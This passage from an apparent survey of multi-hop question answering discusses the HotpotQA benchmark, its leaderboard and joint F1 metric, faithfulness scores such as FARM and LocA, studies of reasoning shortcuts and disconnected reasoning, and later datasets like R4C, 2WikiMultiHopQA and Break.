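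People agreed less on the evidence than on the answers. The original worker's answer exactly matched one of the new answers 83.6% of the time, but their set of supporting facts matched exactly only 61.5% of the time. The F1 scores are much closer, at 91.40 for answers and 90.04 for supporting facts, which suggests that workers usually chose most of the same sentences and differed over one or two. Yang and colleagues thought that choosing evidence might be more subjective. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which extends the task across languages, proposes that a future version accept other correct chains of evidence after people have reviewed them.

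Yang and colleagues also hoped that the marked sentences would teach models to answer better. Training the baseline to predict supporting facts as well as answers raised its answer F1 from 56.19 to 58.28 on the development set. When the model received only the supporting facts as text, it reached 66.98, a much larger gain. The researchers concluded that their way of using the labels was probably not the best.

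### The leaderboard since 2018

On the official HotpotQA leaderboard, entries are ranked by joint F1. Most of the progress in the distractor setting came in the first fourteen months:

| Entry | Date | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | October 2018 | 59.02 | 64.49 | 40.16 |
| QFE | November 2018 | 68.06 | 84.49 | 59.61 |
| HGN-large | December 2019 | 82.19 | 88.47 | 74.21 |
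| FE2H on ALBERT | January 2022 | 84.44 | 89.14 | 76.54 |
| Beam Retrieval | August 2023 | 85.04 | 90.09 | 77.54 |

The baseline's scores here differ slightly from those in the original paper. In the full-wiki setting, the best joint F1 rose from 16.15 in October 2018 to 72.00 in May 2021, with a system called AISO. By then, systems that searched all of Wikipedia scored only a few points lower than those that chose among ten paragraphs. In June 2024, AISO and Beam Retrieval still led their respective rankings.

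*End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the leading system in the distractor setting. The system first scores each of the ten paragraphs together with the question and keeps the best two as possible starting points. It then pairs each starting point with each remaining paragraph and scores the pairs. Keeping two candidates lets it recover when its first choice was wrong. A second model reads only the selected paragraphs, extracts an answer and classifies each sentence as supporting or not. On the development set, the first stage selected exactly the two gold paragraphs for 97.5% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors come from the second model.

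Beam Retrieval matches the original crowd workers on supporting-fact F1 and selects exactly the right set of sentences more often (66.25% against 61.5%), but its answer F1 is about six points lower than theirs. The comparison is rough, since the human scores come from a sample of 1,000 questions and allow several references. Even so, a system that answers less well than people is unlikely to understand the evidence better. It has probably learned the annotators' habits in marking sentences, which a new annotator has to guess.

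Other entries show that a system can answer well while identifying supporting facts poorly. A system built on the language model RoBERTa reached an answer F1 of 80.36 in 2021, slightly higher than that of a system with a joint F1 of 71.45. But it almost never found the exact set of supporting facts, and its joint F1 was only 52.50. York University submitted a system called GAR and a version called GAR-NOSF, apparently trained without supporting facts. Their supporting-fact F1 differed by more than 32 points (87.27 against 54.76), but their answer F1 was nearly the same (71.40 against 71.17). If GAR-NOSF was trained that way, training on supporting facts improved GAR's explanations but barely changed its answers.

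Few new systems joined the leaderboard in the months after Beam Retrieval, but researchers still use the dataset and its scores. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports answer, evidence and joint results. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trains AI agents to do machine learning research, and its training tasks include HotpotQA, with joint F1 as the main measure. The best system in *XHotpotQA* has an answer F1 of 51.62 but a joint F1 of 40.49, a gap that would not show up on an answer-only benchmark.

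*Compiled Memory* describes a conflict between improving answers and improving the choice of supporting facts. The researchers refined the instructions of an agent based on the language model GPT-4o, using lessons extracted from training examples. The first version of their procedure looked only for lessons about reaching the answer. The agent's answers improved, but its choice of supporting facts got worse. The researchers then changed the procedure to look for lessons about both, and specified that better answers with worse evidence did not count as a net gain.

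### When the explanation does not fit the answer

A high joint F1 shows that a system did well on both tasks, but not that its evidence is related to its answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) made this objection in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* after examining the output of two HotpotQA models by hand. The models sometimes took an answer from a sentence they had left out of the explanation, and sometimes included sentences in the explanation that were unrelated to the answer.

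Joint F1 can give the same score to explanations that are not equally useful. Suppose two systems both answer the Malfunkshun question correctly. One marks sentences 1, 2 and 3, which name Malfunkshun and identify its singer as Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone. The other marks sentences 6, 7 and 8, which cover Wood, his death and the release of *Apple*, but never mention Malfunkshun. Each has marked two gold sentences and one other, so both get a joint F1 of 0.5, although only the first explanation would help a user check the answer.

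Joint F1 can also penalize a useful explanation. If a system gives a wrong answer and returns the sentence that led to the error, the user can see what went wrong, but the joint score is 0 because the answer scores 0.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that ignore the gold evidence and test the link between a system's answer and its own explanation. The first, the fact-removal score or FARM, involves deleting sentences and running the system again. Let *r* be the share of answers that change after deleting up to *k* sentences from the explanation, starting with the one the system rated most relevant. Let *i* be the share that change after deleting up to *k* sentences from outside it. Then

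FARM(*k*) = *r* / (1 + *i*).

The FARM score is high when answers depend on the explanation and on little else. For a 2019 model by Peng Qi and colleagues, deleting up to four sentences from the explanation changed 77.1% of the answers, and deleting up to four sentences outside it changed 16.4%. FARM(4) is therefore 0.771 / 1.164, or 0.66.

The second, the answer-location score or LocA, checks whether the answer appears in the explanation. If *I* of a system's *A* answers come from inside its explanations and *O* from outside them, then

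LocA = *I* / (*A* + *O*).

Qi's model took 67.5% of its answers from inside the explanation and 11.6% from outside, which gave it a LocA of 0.60. The shares do not total 100%, partly because some answers come from article titles, which never count as supporting facts.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two ways of tying answers more closely to explanations. Their "Select & Forget" design chooses the supporting facts, then blanks out the model's representations of all other sentences before predicting an answer. The other method leaves the model's design unchanged but adds a training penalty that is zero only if the model assigns high probability to both the correct answer and the gold evidence.

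| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi's model | 63.76 | 79.34 | 52.51 | 66.20 | 60.49 |
| Select & Forget | 59.99 | 80.07 | 50.71 | 75.54 | 70.60 |
| Training penalty | 63.56 | 75.60 | 49.66 | 73.32 | 67.92 |
| Both methods | 60.60 | 77.53 | 48.99 | 76.64 | 75.56 |

Qi's model ranks best of the four on joint F1 and the combination of both methods ranks worst, but their positions are reversed on FARM and LocA.

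To find out which scores better reflected usefulness, the researchers ran a study with 40 participants. Each participant saw 25 questions with answers and explanations from one source: Qi's model, one of the two new methods on its own, or the human annotations. They then judged whether each answer was correct. The share of correct judgements was 10.79% higher with the training penalty than with Qi's model, and 9.17% higher with Select & Forget. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers. With Select & Forget, this may partly reflect general distrust, since its users underestimated its accuracy by 6.4% on average and rejected more correct answers than users of the other two models.

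Joint F1 ranked the three models in the reverse order of how accurately people judged their answers. The rankings by FARM(4) and LocA matched the ranking by how rarely people accepted wrong answers, but not the ranking by correct judgements overall. This is weak support for the new scores, because three models can be ranked in only six ways and a match could easily be chance. The study is more convincing as a counterexample to joint F1, since people judged the answers of the highest-scoring model least accurately.

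Neither FARM nor LocA directly penalizes a long explanation. If a system returned every sentence, it could never take an answer from outside its explanation. There would be no other sentences to delete, so *i* would be zero and FARM would, if anything, go up. The training penalty moved its model some way in this direction, raising the recall of gold sentences from 85.3% to 93.3% while precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%. FARM and LocA are therefore most useful alongside a measure of precision. FARM comes closer than joint F1 to testing faithfulness, and researchers have since run similar deletion tests on large language models.

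Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) complained in *ExpMRC* that almost all work on HotpotQA pursued higher scores with little concern for explainability. They added about 11,000 evidence spans to about 4,000 questions of four kinds, two in English and two in Chinese. They supplied no evidence for training, so that systems could not learn to imitate the annotators.

Cui and colleagues' overall score multiplies the answer score by the evidence F1 for each question, so like joint F1 it does not measure whether the answer and evidence are connected. Several of their baselines choose an answer first and then search the passage for the sentence that best matches it. They accept that such explanations do not necessarily show how a model works internally, but argue that users still benefit from seeing them.

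## How multi-hop questions were answered without multi-hop reasoning, 2019 to 2020

A system can earn a high joint F1 on HotpotQA without combining any evidence, because the score requires the right answer and the right sentences, which the system can find separately. To learn how often this works, researchers built models that cannot combine pieces of text and counted how many multi-hop questions those models still got right.

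### Reading one piece of text at a time

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, had a model score every sentence against the question separately, without access to the other sentences. The model then picked the sentence with the highest score, and the pick counted as correct if the sentence contained the answer. They tried a simple version and a stronger one that also compares individual words:

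| Dataset | Random sentence | Simple model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| WikiHop | 6.5% | 60.9% | 66.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5.4% | 45.4% | 57.2% |

One HotpotQA question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A model is meant to find a sentence that connects the family to The Oberoi Group, then a second sentence that describes the group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". But the question contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can match it to the second sentence without knowing who owns the group.

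Finding the right sentence is easier than answering, because some sentences contain several plausible answers. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents a model that gives full answers. It uses the pretrained language model BERT to read each of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and scores how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

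This model scored an answer F1 of 67.08 on the development set. The best leaderboard entry that Min and colleagues listed in March 2019 scored 69.76 on the test set, and the original HotpotQA baseline, which can combine paragraphs, scored about 59. Most of the leading systems' performance was therefore possible without multi-hop reasoning.

The model did much worse on comparison questions than on bridge questions, which had most of the shortcuts. Min and colleagues estimated that 45% of comparison questions always require both articles, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The model's F1 on those was 54.46, close to chance for a choice between two options. It did well only on the 17% that one article can always settle, such as which of two writers was from England, where its F1 was 70.54.

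### Why one hop was often enough

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account. They set aside 4 with wrong or ambiguous answers and put the rest into four groups:

| Type | Share | What an example asks for | How to answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology | The paragraphs mention several universities, so the reader has to find out which was his |
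| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding | The company had one founder, so the reader can ignore the description |
| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison | One sentence contains everything |

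Many of HotpotQA's distractors were weak partly because a search program chose them for sharing words with the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The gold paragraphs identify the animal as the bonobo and give its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The distractors are mostly about other nature reserves and small French islands. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without knowing what the reserve protects.

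The single-paragraph model could answer many questions from the expected type of answer alone. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model's F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13, although most of the shortened questions seemed to lack essential information.

People could also answer bridge questions without multi-hop reasoning. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these questions with the paragraph containing the answer and eight distractors, but without the gold paragraph that leads to the bridge entity. Their F1 was 82.06, compared with 87.37 for students who saw all ten paragraphs.

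Answer options make guessing by type easier still. Chen and Durrett trained a model on WikiHop, a multiple-choice benchmark, using only the questions and answer options. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that also used the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one question about a person's employer, only one option, a university, could employ anyone. Welbl and colleagues had filtered WikiHop to remove associations between documents and answers, but associations between questions and answers remained.

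Chen and Durrett then made a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. The model without passages scored 68.0%, and two models given the passages scored only 68.8% and 70.0%. Random entities are easy to rule out, so carefully chosen options would probably have lowered all three scores. But one of the models given the passages scored 76.0% on the same options after it was trained to find answers in the text rather than choose from a list. When trained on the options, it had apparently learned an easier method than reading the passages. Chen and Durrett recommended training models to find answers in the text and checking any multiple-choice dataset with a model that isn't given the passage.

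### Six percent or most of the dataset

Yang and colleagues had judged that only 6 of 100 HotpotQA questions could be answered from one paragraph. Min and colleagues found a similar share for the plainest cases. Their single-hop group is 8% of bridge questions, which make up about four fifths of the development set, so the group is about 6% of the whole set.

The studies disagree about questions with weak distractors because a question may need two facts to justify its answer but only one to guess it. Showing that the answer to the *Kiss and Tell* question is right requires evidence of who played Corliss Archer, so by that standard Yang and colleagues were right to count the question as multi-hop. But a reader who sees only one actress with a government position can guess correctly. The crowd workers who wrote the questions could not have prevented this because they never saw the distractors.

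Researchers disagree about what a question with redundant evidence requires. Checking the whole description of the founder of Kaiser Ventures may take two paragraphs, which is presumably why Yang and colleagues would count such a question as multi-hop. Min and colleagues call it single-hop regardless of the distractors, because the company's name is enough to identify him.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that keywords lead straight to the answer in 26 of 50 sampled bridge questions. They cite the *Kiss and Tell* question as relatively hard to shortcut, because "What government position" gives a model few words to match. Min and colleagues' finding that its answer can be guessed does not contradict this, because the guess works only if no other paragraph is about someone with a different government position.

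### Adding stronger distractors

Jiang and Bansal wrote a program to add such paragraphs. One question asks where the company that employed Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. One gold paragraph names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and the other places its headquarters in Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so that word alone leads to the answer. The program removes the shortcut in four steps:

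1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer and replace the answer with a similar one, here "Delhi".
2. Replace the paragraph's title, which is usually the bridge entity, with a random title, here "Valencia Street Circuit". The copy now describes a different company and does not contradict the true answer.
3. Add a genuine paragraph that mentions the new title, so that a model cannot spot the fake by a name that occurs nowhere else.
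4. Remove an original distractor for each added paragraph.

In 50 altered examples that Jiang and Bansal checked, no fake answer conflicted with the real one. They tested the original HotpotQA baseline and a new "two-hop" model, which learns to find the bridge entity first and can focus on different words of the question at each step. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, with four fake paragraphs for each gold paragraph that contained the answer:

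| Model | Original test | Altered test | Altered test, after training on altered examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline trained on supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop trained on supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

When the fake paragraphs made the baseline answer incorrectly, its new answer included text from one of them 96.3% of the time. *Ask to Understand* (2022) found that DFGN, a later model that connects entities in a graph, also did much worse on this kind of data.

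Training on supporting facts improved the baseline by less than a point on HotpotQA's original test but by more than seven points on the altered one. Learning to find the first piece of evidence evidently made the baseline rely less on the shortcut, a benefit the original test could not measure. The two-hop model gained from supporting facts only when it was also trained on altered examples.

A model can make the recovery shown in the last column without multi-hop reasoning. Min and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real Wikipedia paragraphs, using as distractors the eight that their single-paragraph model ranked as most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but rose to 60.10 after training on distractors chosen the same way. Because this model reads one paragraph at a time, it must have learned other shortcuts.

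Searching all of Wikipedia supplies far more distractors. The single-paragraph model's F1 was 38.40 with only the ten paragraphs that a word-matching search returned, and 39.12 with 500. Much of the difficulty was in the search, as with the original baseline. When Min and colleagues added the gold paragraphs to the 500, the F1 rose to 53.12, so the model could still answer many questions in one hop despite the distractors.

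Some questions can be answered from a single paragraph no matter which distractors are added. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, and a paragraph about *The Babadook* describes it as her debut and names the producers. A fake paragraph could offer a different answer only by contradicting the real one.

### Disconnected reasoning

These results show that a model could take shortcuts, but not how much an ordinary model, free to combine paragraphs, relies on them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to estimate this reliance for any model. They define disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, as handling different parts of the evidence independently and only then putting the results together.

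Let *Q* be a question, *C* the set of paragraphs or other facts that come with it, and *F* the supporting facts within *C*. A model *M* meets the DiRe condition on this question if there is some way to split *F* into two non-empty parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂, with no fact in common, such that

*M*(*Q*, *C* without *F*₂) ⊕ *M*(*Q*, *C* without *F*₁) = the correct output.

The symbol ⊕ stands for a trivial way of combining two outputs, which keeps the answer in which the model has more confidence and, as evidence, every fact that appears in either output. Neither input contains all the supporting facts, so a model that meets the condition cannot have connected them.

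The DiRe probe tests this condition by splitting a question's supporting facts into two groups. Two supporting facts can be split in only one way, which turns each question into two inputs. With *n* supporting facts there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible splits, or three when *n* is 3, and the probe uses the one on which the model does best.

Take a question that asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. A distractor mentions another war, which started in 1950. Suppose a model produces these outputs, with made-up confidences:

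| Input | Answer | Confidence | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the fact about India | A wrong answer | 0.3 | The fact about the Cold War |
| Without the fact about the Cold War | India | 0.8 | The fact about India |
| Combined | India | 0.8 | Both supporting facts |

The combined output is perfect, so the model meets the condition for both answer and evidence. It chose India without comparing the years, because no other fact mentions a country becoming independent. If it had also marked the 1950 war in either input, the combined evidence would have a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8, but an exact match of 0.

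Trivedi and colleagues calculate how much of a model's score could come from disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its normal score and its probe score on each question, then averaging across questions. If a model scores 1.0 on a question normally and 0.6 on the probe, they attribute 0.6 to disconnected reasoning and the remaining 0.4 to reasoning that connects the facts.

Trivedi et al. (2020) treated the two gold paragraphs of each HotpotQA question as its supporting facts, because they found the sentence labels too noisy. The language model XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9. They attributed only 17.5 points of this to connected reasoning, while the other 54.4, about three quarters of the score, could be earned through disconnected reasoning. Their version of the original baseline had an F1 of 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from connected reasoning, so by this measure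 almost all of XLNet's improvement was in disconnected reasoning. On a joint score for answers and gold paragraphs, XLNet gained 14 points over the baseline, but only 3 came from connected reasoning.

As a check, Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions. They also briefly trained the ordinary models on probe inputs, in case unfamiliarity with the missing paragraphs was affecting their scores, but the results barely changed.

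Still, the probe measures what a model can do with half the evidence, which may differ from what it does with all of it. The graduate students got most bridge questions right without one of the gold paragraphs, so the probe would presumably attribute much of their score to disconnected reasoning too, even though they may well use both paragraphs when they have them. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently on partial input, and that the probe unfairly penalizes a model that fills in a missing fact from parametric knowledge. The 54.4 points are better read as the part of the score that does not require connected reasoning than as a record of how XLNet reached its answers.

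### Asking whether the evidence is complete

In the Cold War example, a model that never connects the two facts would not notice if one of them disappeared. It would choose India as before and take the 1950 war as its second piece of evidence. A model that connects them would notice that the years no longer match. Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to make HotpotQA harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. Their program turns each question into three inputs:

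1. Both gold paragraphs are present, and one distractor is missing so that all three inputs have the same number of paragraphs. The model should call the evidence sufficient and give the answer and supporting facts.
2. The first gold paragraph is missing, and the model should call the evidence insufficient.
3. The second gold paragraph is missing, and the model should again call the evidence insufficient.

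If the model gets any of the three sufficiency labels wrong, it scores 0 for the question. Otherwise it gets its usual score on the first input. A model that always gives the same label therefore scores 0 overall.

To estimate how much a model could still score through disconnected reasoning, the researchers trained XLNet on probe inputs for both versions of the dataset. Its answer F1 on the probe was 59.8 for the original HotpotQA and 40.7 for the transformed version. The shortcut remained because a model can learn to recognize each gold paragraph separately and report whether both are present. On a joint score for answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could still earn 47 points with Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, 36 with the transformation, and 33 with both.

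A distractor might sometimes supply the information in the missing paragraph, which would make the "insufficient" label wrong. Trivedi and colleagues had people check 115 questions, each with one random distractor, and found 2 where this happened. From this they estimated that people's exact-match scores would fall by about 6 points on the transformed data, much less than the roughly 18 points that the models lost. *FactCG* (2025) applies a similar analysis to models that check claims against documents, contrasting complete with incomplete evidence.

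Tests that delete evidence may not show whether a model follows the reasoning. Deleting a supporting paragraph makes the text as a whole less similar to the question, and a model can detect that without following the reasoning. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on surface features such as the words that the question and the paragraphs share. On MuSiQue, a later multi-hop dataset, the classifier distinguished complete evidence from evidence with one step removed in 92% of pairs. Trivedi and colleagues' test is harder because a model has to label each input separately instead of choosing between two versions, but the same clue is available.

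Han and colleagues also tried keeping every paragraph and breaking the chain by renaming the bridge entity in one of them. The surface classifier then scored 57% on MuSiQue, little better than chance. But on 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, a language model identified the unedited version 99.7% of the time using only the probability of each paragraph's wording, so the edits could be detected without following the chain.

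Another approach is to design questions from the start so that they need every step. *MuSiQue* (2021) does this by composing them from carefully selected single-hop questions.

### Why supporting-fact scores missed the problem

HotpotQA scores evidence as a set of sentences, so a system can find each sentence separately. For the question about the nature reserve, a model can select the paragraph on the reserve because it contains the name Lomako, and the paragraph on bonobos because it is the only one about an animal. Its evidence would get a perfect score without the model using the fact that both paragraphs mention bonobos.

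Trivedi and colleagues found that this works even better for evidence than for answers. After training on probe inputs, XLNet identified the gold paragraphs with a combined F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with 75.7, although no input contained both gold paragraphs. An ordinary XLNet that saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 83.9 on the supporting sentences, so a model could get most of that score without connecting any facts. Schuff and colleagues had objected that a system's evidence may have little to do with its answer. The probe results show that even when the evidence is correct and contains the answer, the system may not have connected one fact to the other.

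Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, broke HotpotQA questions into their single-hop parts and put these to several leading models. The models got many of the parts wrong even when they had answered the whole question correctly, another sign that they could answer without multi-hop reasoning.

In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) tried to reduce disconnected reasoning by changing how a model is trained. During training, they add up the model's predictions from three inputs: the full text, one paragraph surrounded by unrelated ones, and the other paragraphs with that one garbled. The predictions from the last two inputs are meant to capture whatever the model can learn from shortcuts. At test time, they use only the prediction from the full text.

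The method mainly changed how models choose evidence. For a BERT-based model, it reduced the probe's F1 for supporting sentences from 64.1 to 54.6, with little change in the model's normal scores. The probe's F1 for answers fell only from 47.5 to 45.5 for the same model, and it rose from 44.5 to 48.3 for DFGN.

Guo and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Before the new training, the BERT model's probe score for gold paragraphs was 73.9 by F1 but only 17.3 by exact match. This is probably because models trained on HotpotQA learn to select two paragraphs every time. When one gold paragraph is missing, they add a distractor, so their selection scores zero by exact match but still earns substantial credit by F1. The new training reduced the exact-match score to 3.7.

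*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) studies models that write their evidence as text before the answer. Among the smaller models, one that wrote only an answer scored an answer F1 of 51.1 on the probe. Writing the titles and supporting facts first lowered this to 45.5. The paper's own system, SeqGraph, also uses Wikipedia links to connect each entity with the paragraph about it. This lowered the probe F1 slightly further, to 44.7, and raised the normal answer F1 from 75.7 to 77.6.

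One example question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964. The correct answer is the Dewey Lake Monster, also called the Michigan Bigfoot, and the gold evidence includes a paragraph describing Bigfoot as a creature of American folklore. The model without the graph answered correctly but cited a paragraph about Chessie, a sea monster, instead of the one about Bigfoot. SeqGraph cited exactly the right evidence but answered "Bigfoot" instead of the Dewey Lake Monster.

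## Datasets built to require every step, 2020 to 2024

To counter these shortcuts, some researchers made the gold evidence more precise than a list of sentences, so that a system would have to show how the facts connect. Others changed how they built the questions, so that a system that skipped a step would be less likely to reach the answer.

### Derivations in R4C

In R4C, Inoue and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's supporting facts with derivations, which are explanations made of small entity-relation steps. In the Mother Love Bone example, one gold sentence contains the facts that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact belongs in a derivation. The dataset covers 4,588 HotpotQA questions, with three derivations each. Other workers judged that they could answer the development questions from a derivation alone in 95.2% of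 cases, and the researchers discarded the rest.

To score a derivation, a program pairs each of the system's steps with at most one reference step and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, *c*. Precision is *c* divided by the number of steps the system returned, and recall is *c* divided by the number of reference steps. In one example, a system returns three steps, the reference has five, and the best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The total is 1.9, so precision is 0.63, recall is 0.38 and F1 is 0.475.

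The similarity depends on how many single-character edits would turn one phrase into the other, so it measures spelling and not meaning. If it is one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer phrase, "is in" and "is located in" have a similarity of only 0.38. "May 5, 1939" and "May 5, 1938" have a similarity of 0.91, although at most one can be the correct birth date. Having three references makes low scores for correct paraphrases less likely, but it doesn't prevent high scores for wrong facts.

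Inoue and colleagues tested two simple programs that started from the gold supporting facts, rather than a question-answering system. One extracted every relation it could, which gave a recall of 52.3 but a precision of 11.4. The other took the main verb of each sentence and the phrase after it, and reached an F1 of 55.4, compared with 75.6 for people. Having the right sentences is therefore not enough to produce a good derivation. But the second program did not use the question, so a system can get a good part of the score without reasoning about what was asked.

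### Short written summaries

R4C's derivations later served as training data for a system that writes its own explanations. *Summarize-then-Answer* (Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in a film based on what novel?" The two selected sentences total 77 words, and one starts with "His film roles" without naming the actor. The new system instead wrote 21 words, stating that Rowe plays Costa in *The Golden Compass* and that the film is based on *Northern Lights*. A second model answered from this summary alone.

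The researchers started with a news summarization model and trained it on derivations for 2,379 questions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward short, readable summaries that led the second model to the right answer.

Crowd workers also judged whether human-made explanations were sufficient. They accepted HotpotQA's gold supporting facts for 72 of 100 questions and the R4C derivations for 90. All the insufficient sets of supporting facts contained the answer, but readers needed the surrounding text to interpret them, for example to find out whom a pronoun referred to.

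The gap between the two kinds of machine-made explanation was much smaller:

| Measure | Selected sentences | Written summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times shorter than the input | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Judged sufficient | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer F1 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| XF1 | 60.5 | 63.7 |

XF1 is the average answer F1 when every answer with an insufficient explanation counts as 0. The judgements cover 200 explanations of each kind, so the difference in sufficiency is only five explanations. Part of the loss in answer F1 may be a good sign, because the second model got 27 answers right from insufficient sentences but only 17 from insufficient summaries. Inoue and colleagues suspect that the sentences, being longer, offered more cues for shortcuts.

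The second model cannot use anything outside the summary, but the first model receives the question and all the selected paragraphs. The first model could therefore find an answer by a shortcut and then write a summary to support it, and it was rewarded partly for including the gold answer. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that their summaries show which facts the system used but not how it combined them.

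### Triples and logical rules in 2WikiMultiHopQA

Derivations are expensive to write by hand. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from Wikidata instead, each with its explanation attached. They called the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA. For a question with a bridge entity, their program works as follows:

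1. Start from an entity and follow two facts. The father of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, was the 6th Earl, whose own father was the 5th Earl.
2. Check that the first Wikipedia article mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the second article mentions the answer.
3. Turn the facts into a question with a handwritten template.
4. Store the two facts as evidence triples, along with the sentences that mention the bridge entity and the answer.

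An ordinary bridge question spells out both relations, as in a question about the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*. For some questions, Ho and colleagues used one of 28 logical rules to merge the two relations into one:

father(*a*, *b*) ∧ father(*b*, *c*) ⇒ paternal grandfather(*a*, *c*)

The question becomes "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" *ConRAG* (2026) points out that this wording gives no hint of the bridge. Only 7,478 questions, about 4% of the dataset, are of this kind.

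Ho and colleagues extended the original HotpotQA baseline to produce triples as well as answers and sentences. They compared it with graduate students on 100 questions (all scores are F1):

| System and test | Answer | Sentences | Triples | All three jointly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, full test set | 43.93 | 65.26 | 14.94 | 5.41 |
| Baseline, human sample | 58.48 | 69.90 | 16.74 | 9.79 |
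| Average student, human sample | 82.34 | 92.63 | 75.63 | 66.69 |

Triples were the hardest part for both the students and the baseline model. Ho and colleagues think that names explain much of the students' difficulty, since a person can have several names in Wikidata and only one is counted as correct. On questions built with a logical rule, the baseline's answer F1 was 62.60 but its triple F1 was 2.85, so it often found the right answer, such as a person's grandfather, without being able to state the two father-and-son relations that connect them. A separate part of the model produced the triples, so this doesn't prove that the answers came from shortcuts, but they clearly didn't depend on a correct chain of triples.

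Automatic construction also introduced errors. The program checked only that a sentence mentioned the right entity, not that it expressed the right relation. It could therefore use a sentence about Rakel Dink heading the Hrant Dink Foundation as evidence that Hrant Dink was her husband. Ho and colleagues found such mismatches in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

The templates did not eliminate shortcuts either. A single-hop model averaged an F1 of 86.7 across the generated data. Ho and colleagues moved the questions it solved, 80% of the total, into the training set and drew the test questions from the rest. A single-hop model scored 55.9 on their dataset, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. The lower score is an improvement, but it is still higher than that of their multi-hop baseline, which had an older design.

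### Scoring the steps themselves

Derivations and triples state facts but leave out what to do with them. The HotpotQA question "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" appears in both R4C and Break, the decomposition dataset of Wolfson and colleagues. The third row below shows how 2WikiMultiHopQA's format would represent it:

| Style | Annotation |
| --- | --- |
| Supporting facts (HotpotQA) | The opening sentence of each man's article |
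| Derivation (R4C) | Scott Derrickson – is – an American director; Ed Wood – was – an American filmmaker |
| Evidence triples | (Scott Derrickson, country of citizenship, United States); (Ed Wood, country of citizenship, United States) |
| Decomposition (Break) | 1. Scott Derrickson; 2. Ed Wood; 3. the nationality of #1; 4. the nationality of #2; 5. whether #3 is the same as #4 |

Only the decomposition includes the comparison, and only the other three show what the nationalities are.

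Break contains 83,978 decompositions of questions about texts, images and databases. Annotators saw only the question, and they could write the steps using words from it, 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as filtering a set, counting it or comparing two results. Experts judged 97.4% of 500 sampled decompositions to be correct.

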